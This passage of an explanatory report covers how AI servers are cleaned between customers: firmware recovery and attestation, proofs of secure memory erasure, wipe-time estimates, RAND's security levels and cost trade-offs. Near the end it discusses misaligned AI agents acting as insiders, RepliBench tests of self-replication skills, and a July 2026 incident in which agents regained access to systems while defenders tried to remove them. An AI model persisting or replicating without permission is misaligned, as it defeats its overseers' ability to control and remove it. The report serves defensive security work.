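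Recovery is probably the most useful of the three abilities for a server that is changing hands. Under the draft, an authorized person can trigger it even when the device has detected nothing wrong. An operator can therefore restore every device's firmware at each handover without first deciding whether an attack took place. After Eclypsium's test, IBM said it would do much the same with its BMCs.

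Recovery restores only firmware and critical settings. It doesn't erase the previous customer's files, and the draft doesn't require it to. Open-source work on these features is also unfinished. OpenPRoT's *Firmware Resiliency*, part of an open specification for roots of trust, summarizes NIST's three principles, but its sections on resilience are still marked "TBD".

### What happens between two customers

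The usual steps at handover are to erase the drives, reinstall or check the firmware, and install a new operating system. *Supporting Security Sensitive Tenants in a Bare-Metal Cloud* (Mosayyebzadeh, Mohan and colleagues, 2019) reviewed how companies that rented out whole servers dealt with firmware. Some reinstalled it, some checked it, and others used special hardware or software to keep customers from changing it. It was often unclear which method a company used, and customers could not check the result.

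Mosayyebzadeh and colleagues give three examples of systems that did nothing to ensure that firmware was intact: the research clouds CloudLab and Chameleon, and Foreman, an open-source tool for installing servers. All of this describes practice in 2019, and larger companies may well do more now.

Each step leaves something for the others to deal with:

| Step | What it deals with | What it leaves |
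|---|---|---|
| Erase the drives | Old files, checkpoints and login tokens | Anything in firmware or memory |
| Reinstall firmware | Altered code, even if its version number looks current | Components that the installer doesn't cover, or that only pretend to accept the new copy |
| Attest the server | Unexpected code at start-up | Old data, and components that can't report |

Drive erasure is the slowest of these steps if the operator overwrites everything. Mosayyebzadeh and colleagues say it takes hours per server, during which the operator can't rent the machine out. This gives operators a reason to choose a quick erase, which, like reformatting, may leave most of the old data readable. An installation tool's default "erase" setting may not be a full sanitize, so anyone relying on one should check what it does. On drives that have encrypted everything from the start, cryptographic erase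 mostly removes the need to choose between speed and safety.

### Bolted: attestation by the customer

Mosayyebzadeh and colleagues built a system called Bolted to let customers check a server themselves. The provider keeps control of the network and the building, and a cautious customer can run everything else.

A new server first goes into an "airlock", a separate network where it can't reach other customers' machines or infect others waiting for their checks. It starts LinuxBoot, a small, open-source firmware, and its TPM sends signed measurements to a verifier that the customer controls. If the measurements match the customer's list, the server joins the customer's network and receives its operating system and encryption keys. Otherwise, it goes into a pool of rejected machines.

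The customer can also build LinuxBoot from its public source code and get exactly the same file, and so the same hash, without relying on the provider for the correct value. This doesn't work for firmware that only the manufacturer can supply, so the provider has to publish the expected measurements for that firmware.

The researchers measured how long it took to get one server ready:

| Setup | Time |
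|---|---|
| Bolted with LinuxBoot, no attestation | Under 3 minutes |
| Bolted with LinuxBoot and attestation | Under 4 minutes |
| Bolted with ordinary UEFI firmware, attestation, and encrypted disk and network traffic | About 7 minutes |
| Foreman, with no security checks | About 11 minutes |

Attestation added about 25% to the setup time, or less than a minute with LinuxBoot. Bolted was still faster than Foreman because it didn't copy a whole operating system to a local drive. The server started from network storage and fetched only the parts it needed, typically less than 1% of the stored image. LinuxBoot started the machine in 40 seconds, versus about four minutes with the ordinary firmware. Mosayyebzadeh and colleagues concluded that speed was no longer a good reason to skip attestation, and their figures support this for a single server.

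Starting from network storage also left nothing on the local drives to erase. This setup suits AI work less well, because training needs fast local storage. When local drives are needed, Bolted can encrypt them with a temporary key held only in memory, so cutting the power works as a cryptographic erase.

LinuxBoot also overwrites main memory with zeros before the next customer can run anything, and a customer who has confirmed that LinuxBoot is installed can expect this after they leave. But Mosayyebzadeh and colleagues assume here that the provider can't replace the firmware remotely through the BMC. That assumption could fail on a server with a compromised BMC.

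Bolted can also keep checking a server after it starts. In one test, the researchers ran a script that was not on the approved list. The verifier detected it in under a second, and the other servers had cut off their encrypted connections to that machine about three seconds after the violation.

Encryption added far more overhead than attestation. For customers who didn't trust the provider's network, it slowed a large sorting job by about 30% and one communication-heavy scientific program by about 200%. Training a model across many servers also involves constant communication, so encryption could slow it substantially too, although newer network cards may handle encryption better than the 2019 equipment did.

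The experiments were small. Start-up times stayed roughly level with up to eight servers starting at once but rose sharply at 16, partly because the prototype could put only one server through the airlock at a time. The 16 servers had no TPM, so the researchers simulated one. A company with thousands of servers would have to run many checks in parallel, which looks like ordinary engineering, but the researchers didn't test it.

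### What attestation can miss

Bolted could attest only the firmware that the main processor runs. Mosayyebzadeh and colleagues list BMCs, some GPUs and network cards, drives, and a management processor inside Intel's chips among the parts it didn't cover. When they wrote, such parts had no standard way to prove to an outsider what they were running. Many newer accelerators and network chips can do so, but any component that can't leaves part of the server unchecked. An operator should therefore ask the manufacturer for a list of every component with rewritable firmware that shows which ones can attest.

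Genuine firmware can also have security flaws, as Supermicro's repeated patches illustrate, and a signature shows only who made it. Attestation is more informative because it reveals exactly which version a server is running. If an attacker reinstalled an old, signed version with a known flaw, that version would pass a signature check but fail attestation, provided the operator had removed it from the known-good list. Regenscheid's draft also describes a defence in which the device itself requires extra authorization before accepting an older version.

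Measurements mostly describe code as it loads. If an attacker breaks into a running program without changing its file, the recorded hash stays the same. Bolted's continuous checks have this limit too, since they measure files as the server opens them. A restart would normally remove malicious code that exists only in memory, so the limit matters less for a machine between customers than for one in service.

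A harder problem is a compromised component that reports on itself, as the BMCs infected with iLOBleed did. Attestation avoids this only when the attacker doesn't control whatever takes the measurement. Nothing can independently measure the root of trust at the bottom of the chain, and Regenscheid's draft says it has to be trusted "because its misbehavior cannot be detected". The operator has to rely on the manufacturer's design and supply chain.

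Even perfect attestation would verify a server's code but wouldn't detect leftover data, so the server could pass every check with a previous customer's checkpoint still on one of its drives.

### Leaving no room for anything else

*Secure Code Update for Embedded Devices via Proofs of Secure Erasure* (Perito and Tsudik, 2010) describes a method that makes a device prove it has no space left for malicious code, rather than searching the device for such code. Perito and Tsudik designed the method for cheap equipment such as industrial sensors, which often has no security chip.

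Suppose a device has exactly n bits of writable memory. The verifier sends it n random bits, which the device stores and returns only after receiving all of them. If the returned bits match those sent, the verifier installs new software. If sending and returning overlapped, the device could return the early bits and reuse their space.

The proof works because random bits can't be compressed. If the device secretly keeps k bits of old data, it has only n − k bits for the new message. It can then distinguish at most 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ of the 2ⁿ messages that the verifier might have sent, so

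chance of a correct answer ≤ 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ ÷ 2ⁿ = 2⁻ᵏ

The device would have less than a one in 10²⁴ chance of keeping just 10 bytes (80 bits) undetected, and a login token is longer than 10 bytes. These odds don't depend on how sophisticated the malicious code is or how much computing power it has.

The method also requires the verifier to know the device's true capacity, because an extra memory chip could hold the old data. The device must get no outside help, since another computer could store the random bits for it. Perito and Tsudik also assume that nobody has modified the hardware and that a small program for receiving and sending the bits is stored in memory that software can't change.

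Returning all n bits is slow, so Perito and Tsudik also proposed having the device return a short code calculated from the whole message, using a key made from the last bits to arrive. The device can't start the calculation until it has the key, so it has to store the rest of the message until then. Unlike the full reply, this version isn't secure against an attacker with unlimited computing power. *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols* (Gil-Pons, Mauw and Trujillo-Rasua, 2025) describes its security proof as informal.

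*Secure Memory Erasure in the Presence of Man-in-the-Middle Attackers* (2019) points out that such a proof would be useful when a device changes hands, because the old owner would know that their data was gone and the new owner would know that the device came without malicious software. But these proofs don't replace sanitization. Gil-Pons and colleagues explain that the proofs are meant to remove malware and don't try to defeat advanced forensic recovery.

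### Stopping outside help with a clock

*Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements* (Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues, 2024) notes that enforcing the requirement for no outside help could mean jamming radio signals or putting the device in a metal cage. It substitutes a weaker requirement, that any helper must be slower to reach than the device's own memory. After the device fills its memory, the verifier asks for the contents of randomly chosen locations and rejects late answers, because a device that had to ask a distant helper would miss the deadline.

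They also found a way to avoid sending so much data. The verifier sends a short random seed, and the device uses it to calculate the values that fill its memory. Each value is a hash that depends on several earlier ones:

value at n = hash(n, values at the earlier points linked to n)

A cheating device might throw some values away and recalculate them when asked. The researchers chose the links so that recalculating a missing value requires a long series of other hashes, which takes longer than the deadline allows.

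Checking random places can't prove that every last bit has gone. If a share of the memory doesn't hold the right values, then roughly

chance of escaping detection = (1 − missing share)^(number of checks)

Gil-Pons and colleagues give the example of a device with 8 KB of memory. If the device passes 71 timed checks, the verifier can conclude that it has erased 90% of its memory. A cheating device would have at most a one-in-a-thousand chance of passing.

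Gil-Pons and colleagues also ran the first direct comparison of these methods, testing seven over Bluetooth on three small devices with 138 to 440 KB of memory. All seven were feasible, though slow devices needed several seconds, and none was best in every setting. One older method could prove the erasure of only a thirty-second of the memory. Another required work that grew with the square of the memory size, so doubling the memory would quadruple the time. That method would be far too slow for an AI accelerator, which has over 600,000 times as much memory as any device in the test.

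### How long an AI server would take

The shortest possible time to fill a machine is its capacity divided by the speed at which data can reach it:

time = capacity ÷ bandwidth

The table applies this to the DGX B300, using a 400-gigabit network link (50 GB a second) and two drive write speeds. Both write speeds come from *Memory Wipes*, samdorey's account of tests by Amodo Design. One is the low end of what manufacturers advertise for recent drives, and the other is the average the testers measured while filling an older 1 TB drive.

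| What the verifier fills | Capacity | Speed | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One accelerator's memory | 288 GB | 50 GB/s | 6 seconds |
| All eight accelerators and main memory | 4.3 TB | 50 GB/s | 1.4 minutes |
| One data drive, at the advertised speed | 3.84 TB | 8.5 GB/s | 7.5 minutes |
| One data drive, at the measured speed | 3.84 TB | 0.17 GB/s | 6.4 hours |
| Eight data drives in turn, at the measured speed | 30.7 TB | 0.17 GB/s | 51 hours |

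The older drive was supposed to write 4 GB a second and did so until it had used up its fast cache, after about 12 GiB, when its speed fell sharply. Data-centre drives should hold their speed better, so the true time for a DGX B300 is probably well below 51 hours, particularly if the operator fills all the drives at once. Still, the drives, not the accelerators, determine how long the process takes.

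Sending random data over the network is slow for larger systems, and samdorey estimates it would take two to three hours for a full rack with 500 TB of memory and storage. Amodo therefore used the method from Bursuc and colleagues, in which the machine generates its own data from a seed. This removes the network delay, but to fill 130 GiB the machine has to calculate about 9.1 trillion values of 32 bytes each. It keeps only about 4.4 billion of them and discards the rest because they would be too easy to recalculate. At the speed Amodo measured on an ordinary processor, these calculations would take 61 hours.

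Splitting the memory into smaller chunks cut the time greatly, because each chunk needs a simpler pattern of links. The chunks can't be too small, or a cheat could recalculate a missing value before the deadline. Amodo assumed a deadline of one millisecond, in which its processor could calculate 40,900 hashes, and chose chunks large enough that recalculating a missing value would take at least 65,536 hashes. It estimated 43 minutes for all the volatile memory in a GB200 tray, one of the server units in an NVIDIA rack, based on tests on servers with H200 accelerators. Including the tray's 15 TB of drives raised the estimate to over 24 hours.

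Both figures are extrapolations. Amodo ran its complete demonstration on a Raspberry Pi 5, a hobbyist's computer, filling over 1,900 MB of the 2 GB of memory and all of an attached drive. The original post also gave incorrect wipe times, which its author later corrected.

### Proposals for checking AI hardware

Beyond ordinary server handover, these experiments could help verify an agreement between rival countries to limit how they develop AI. Each country would want to check that the other was running only declared work in its data centres. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Cankaya proposes recording the network traffic of AI servers and recalculating random samples of their work. Wiping the machines' memory would help by stopping an operator from keeping an undeclared model or dataset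 on them from one period to the next.

Attestation is a poor fit here because it requires trust in the manufacturer and the supply chain, and a government might not trust a rival's chips or even chips that a rival has owned. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) outlines checks that do depend on secure start-up features, and warns that malicious chips could exchange data without logging it. A proof of secure erasure requires less trust because it works even if the software on the machine is hostile.

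The most obvious objection to wiping is the time it takes. A 43-minute wipe once a week would take up 0.4% of a server's time, but a 24-hour wipe would take up 14%. Cankaya wants the checking equipment to cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%, so governments and companies would probably not accept losing 14% of a server's time either. samdorey suggests wiping only part of each system at a time, or designing data centres that keep storage separate from the accelerators.

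Outside help is a more fundamental problem in a data centre than for a lone sensor, because AI servers have extremely fast connections to their neighbours. Cankaya estimates that fetching data takes one to two microseconds from another server's memory and 0.07 to 0.2 microseconds from local memory. Amodo's one-millisecond deadline is hundreds of times longer than a fetch from another server, so it can stop a machine from recalculating its answers but not from fetching them from another server. The inspectors would have to disconnect each server or wipe all of them at once. Cankaya knows of no demonstration that timing over a network can distinguish one server's memory from another's.

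The spare space on flash drives, which Cankaya lists as an open question, also makes capacity uncertain. Network switches also have memory, and samdorey has not yet worked out how to wipe it.

Some memory has to stay unwiped because the machine needs a working operating system and drivers to run the test. Amodo aims to keep this memory below 1 GiB. That is too small for the weights of any leading model, but an adapter, an agent's notes or a set of credentials would fit easily.

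Random checks have the same bias toward large things. For an accelerator with 288 GB, these are the numbers of checks that would give a 99.9% chance of noticing a gap:

| Memory not holding the right values | Checks needed | Time at one check per millisecond |
|---|---|---|
| 1 GB | About 2,000 | 2 seconds |
| 1 MB | About 2 million | 33 minutes |
| 1 KB | About 2 billion | 23 days |

Running checks in parallel would shorten these times but not change the pattern. The method could be a practical way to show that an accelerator no longer holds a large model, but it is nearly useless for showing that a password is gone. An operator worried about passwords would do better to change them.

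In an ordinary handover, a company that trusts its own staff and suppliers gains little from proving that a machine is clean. It can clear volatile memory with a documented reset or by unplugging the server, and erase the drives with their built-in functions, in far less time than a proof would take. The proof is worth the effort only when the person who needs convincing doesn't trust the machine's owner.

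## How much assurance does each kind of threat call for?

Most machines that change hands need only a proper drive erase, a clean system image and new credentials. An operator should also reinstall the firmware if an outsider could have altered it. No wipe gives strong assurance against the most capable states, so a company has to rely mainly on keeping them away from the machine.

### RAND's five security levels

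*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research organization RAND, provides a common scale for these threats. It defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the attackers that a system at each level can probably stop. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some measures that bear on wipes |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Tools for quickly removing compromised devices |
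| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights only on servers, with controls on copies |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Frequent comparison of systems with a known-good image |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers | Audited hardware and confidential computing |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | An isolated network, strict device inspections and keys that nobody can recover |

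The levels are based largely on interviews with 32 experts, who mostly agreed about SL1 and SL2 but much less about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a state that made attacking it a priority. In 2024, RAND considered SL5 "currently not possible" and thought achieving it would probably require help from national security agencies.

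Several groups have since tried to make it possible. *Security*, a talk published by FAR.AI in May 2025, describes a new task force of about 40 people who hoped to do so within three years. By March 2026 the task force had 100 people on its technical side, and Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) had set out its first draft rules in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. They want AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national programme with the same goal. There is also work on lower levels, and the agenda for a July 2026 NIST workshop (NIST, 2026) lists a talk on an SL3 standard from RAND as well as one on SL5.

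### What the levels require for disposal and firmware

RAND's summary tables mention disposal only once, at SL2, and that item concerns printed paper. The rules for drives come from other standards that the levels require. SL4, for example, requires a company to meet the "High" grade of FedRAMP, the US government's security programme for cloud services. According to Cloudaware's *MP-6 Media Sanitization*, FedRAMP requires sanitization under NIST's 800-88 guide before storage media are thrown away, reused or released from the organization's control. The strength of the method must match the sensitivity of the data. The same rule applies at FedRAMP's Low and Moderate grades, so a company moving up RAND's levels applies the same rule for erasing drives to more sensitive data. The guidance behind the rule, as reproduced by Open Security Architecture, covers network equipment and other devices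 whose storage is hard to remove.

The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues has no rule on sanitizing media. The full version will probably add one, because the draft covers only measures that take years to prepare and the full version will build on government standards that include FedRAMP High. But the omission matters because the design would create more drives to erase. It would put the most sensitive weights in isolated enclaves with a hard limit on how fast data can leave. Anything too large for that limit would have to travel on encrypted physical media, so staff would routinely carry drives holding complete models.

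The draft is much more specific about firmware. An accelerator in an enclave must accept only firmware signed by its manufacturer, even if an attacker fully controls the server around it, and must be able to prove which firmware it started with. The company tests a sample of accelerators before accepting them, and inspects critical hardware before first use and periodically afterwards, using methods such as X-rays and electrical tests. Current products don't meet this standard. Thiergart and colleagues note that on NVIDIA's Blackwell accelerators, memory isolation and code checks depend on a protected area of the server's main processor, and that manufacturers don't claim their products resist physical attacks.

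The NIST draft *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026) ranks firmware tampering among the most significant threats to AI data centres and also lists uncleared accelerator memory as a risk. The main defence it proposes against firmware attacks is a hardware root of trust.

### Four threats and four wipes

RAND's levels describe whole organizations, so they don't translate directly into wipes. This is a rough match:

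| Threat | Reasonable wipe |
|---|---|
| Accidental leftovers | Purge the drives, reset the accelerators and replace any login tokens |
| An ordinary intruder | Reimage from a known-good copy, replace every credential the intruder could have reached, and check shared storage |
| An attacker able to alter firmware | All of the above, plus reinstalling and attesting the firmware of every component that allows it |
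| A state-level attacker | Destroy the drives that held sensitive weights, and stop using a suspect machine for sensitive work |

**Accidental leftovers.** The evidence is strongest for this threat, and most of it involves skipped erasures, as at Morgan Stanley, rather than weak methods. A company worried about leftovers should therefore spend money on tracking drives before buying a stronger erasure method. The remaining doubt is about drives that leave outside the normal process. Guo and Tomlinson say hardware in the largest AI data centres fails daily and sometimes hourly, so broken parts are constantly being removed, and a failed drive may not respond to an erase command.

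**An ordinary intruder** who gets in with a stolen password usually leaves files, accounts and programs on the system drives, and reimaging removes all of these. When OpenAI replaced its package service in July 2026, this removed the agents' accounts and plugins, but the agents came back by other routes. The Cloud Security Alliance advises companies to test rapid recovery from known-good images before an incident, and to rehearse for an agent that persists in their systems. RAND's SL3 comparison with a known-good image can also show which machines have changed, but only in the parts the image covers.

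The main doubt is whether the image itself is clean. RAND says most advanced intrusions go undiscovered for years. If an intruder arrived in March and the company made its image in June, reimaging could put the intruder's code back. A company should therefore keep some older images, or be able to build a new one from sources it has checked.

**An attacker able to alter firmware.** Altering firmware depends more on access than on skill, as Eclypsium's SoftLayer test showed. According to Guo and Tomlinson, attacks on a server's start-up firmware become feasible once someone has full access to the server, either by renting it or through its BMC. If an outsider has had that kind of access, the operator should reinstall the firmware without waiting for signs of an attack.

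The evidence for this wipe is reasonable but incomplete. Attestation works for a server's main firmware, but nobody seems to have published a test in which they infected servers with a realistic implant, put them through a cloud company's full clean-up and checked every component.

For a **state-level attacker**, Thiergart and colleagues plan for an operation comparable to 1,000 people working for years, with a budget of up to $1 billion and knowledge years ahead of what is public. Such an attacker might alter a chip before the company receives it, which no wipe would fix. Destroying drives still makes sense because it removes one of the cheaper ways to get the weights. Little public evidence exists about how well other defenses work. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said the vast majority of the state attacks they knew of had never become public.

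### An AI as capable as a state

An AI with a state's hacking skills would be a different problem, because it might already be working inside the company. Guo and Tomlinson count autonomous agents among a data centre's insiders. A foreign intelligence service might buy a company's old drives or bribe a technician, but an agent is more likely to use the storage, credentials and software services it can reach from where it runs. Shredding drives would do little to stop it, so the operator should put more effort into shared storage and stolen keys.

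Thiergart and colleagues say that defences against states and against misaligned AI (AI whose goals conflict with its developer's) overlap substantially, and they leave measures specific to AI for later drafts. The defences do overlap for weights, but bandwidth limits, like drive shredders, mostly protect large amounts of data. If an enclave let out only 1 MB a second, copying the 1.4 TB version of Kimi-K3.1-Pro would take 16 days, which leaves time to notice, but copying half a megabyte of agent notes would take half a second. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, which applies the five-level approach to a company's research ideas, points out that some of these can also leak quickly, through a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen.

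The UK AI Security Institute built RepliBench (2025) to measure the skills an AI would need to keep itself running without permission. Its 86 tasks, in 20 groups, cover four abilities: obtaining money and computing power, getting hold of model weights, setting up a copy on another machine, and keeping that copy running for a long time. The institute tested the parts separately and did not let a model attempt the whole sequence in the real world.

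The best of the five models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 groups, or on nine when the institute counted only the hardest version of each task. These scores gave the model ten attempts and counted one success as a pass, which makes them look more impressive than they are. If each attempt has an independent chance p of working, then

chance of at least one success in ten = 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰

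and a p of only 7% gives 52%. On the other hand, an operator running thousands of agents is giving them far more than ten attempts. The institute concluded that the models were not yet a credible threat. They had particular trouble with identity checks and with setting up copies that would last, the ability closest to surviving a wipe.

That conclusion is now old. In December 2025 the institute reported that success on its replication tests had risen from about 5% in 2023 to about 60% in 2025, and models have improved a great deal since. The July 2026 incident is better evidence about persistence than any of these scores, because agents regained access to real systems while defenders were trying to remove them. But in the published accounts, only notes, files and credentials lasted. Keeping access for four days while the developer pays for the computers does not show that a model could find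 and run its own. It seems safest to assume that current agents can do most of the separate steps, and that nobody outside the labs knows how reliably they could combine them.

### The price of being careful

Whether an operator should destroy a suspect machine, rebuild it or just check it depends partly on cost. Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* observes that the value of lost computing time complicates decisions about containing an attack and recovering from it. A precaution pays for itself if

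reduction in the chance of a loss × size of the loss > cost of the precaution

Prices change quickly, so suppose a data drive costs $1,000, a server with eight accelerators costs $400,000, and each accelerator earns $5 an hour. For the size of the loss, one crude stand-in is the cost of training the model. RAND cites estimates of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Gemini Ultra, both from 2023. At the lower figure:

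| Precaution | Cost | Smallest reduction in risk that justifies it |
|---|---|---|
| Reimage one server, with an hour's lost work | $40 | 1 in 2 million |
| Leave one server idle for a week | $6,720 | 1 in 11,600 |
| Destroy ten drives | $10,000 | 1 in 7,800 |
| Destroy one server | $400,000 | 1 in 195 |
| Stop a cluster of 10,000 accelerators for a day | $1.2 million | 1 in 65 |

Training cost could be too high or too low a measure of the loss from a theft. The owner still has the model, and its commercial value falls as newer models appear. But if a stolen model helped someone carry out a serious attack, the harm to other people could be far greater than $78 million. If a server has only ever run a public model, leaking the weights causes no loss, and the operator needs to think only about credentials, customer data and control of the machine.

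The figures also leave out staff time and the cost of delays. Guo and Tomlinson warn that one failed machine can set off a chain of problems that halts a weeks-long training run, so removing a single server at the wrong moment could cost much more than $40.

### Rebuild on any doubt, or check in proportion?

People who favour rebuilding any system in doubt can cite Hugging Face, which did so. Investigating each machine might have taken longer than replacing its software, and could still have reached the wrong conclusion. The argument is stronger for firmware, because a compromised component can fake its own update, as iLOBleed did.

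The argument for proportionate checks depends on firmware implants being rare, as they seem to be. If one server in a fleet of 10,000 has altered firmware, and a check finds it but also wrongly flags 1% of the clean ones, the operator has about 101 suspect servers, of which 100 are clean. Destroying all 101 would cost around $40 million, while reinstalling their software and firmware, at an hour each, would cost about $4,000 in lost work.

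Destroying a machine also forces the company to buy a replacement. Guo and Tomlinson describe the supply chain for AI hardware as concentrated and poorly secured, so a new server is not necessarily safer than one the company has watched for two years. Destruction eliminates the evidence of what happened to the machine, and it does nothing about a stolen password or an altered image in shared storage.

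Much of this disagreement goes away once operators treat rebuilding and destroying hardware as separate decisions. Rebuilding a single server takes so little effort that almost any doubt justifies it, if the operator can choose when to do it. Drives that held valuable unreleased weights are cheap enough to destroy routinely. Accelerators, by contrast, hold no weights once their memory has cleared, so the only good reason to scrap one is a specific suspicion about its firmware or hardware that reinstalling and attesting can't settle. Even then, the operator may be able to replace just the suspect board, or move the server to a separate network and use it for public models.

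Selling a suspect server is worse than any of these choices. It recovers some of the $400,000, but it passes a possible implant to a buyer who knows less about the machine and has no reason to look for one.
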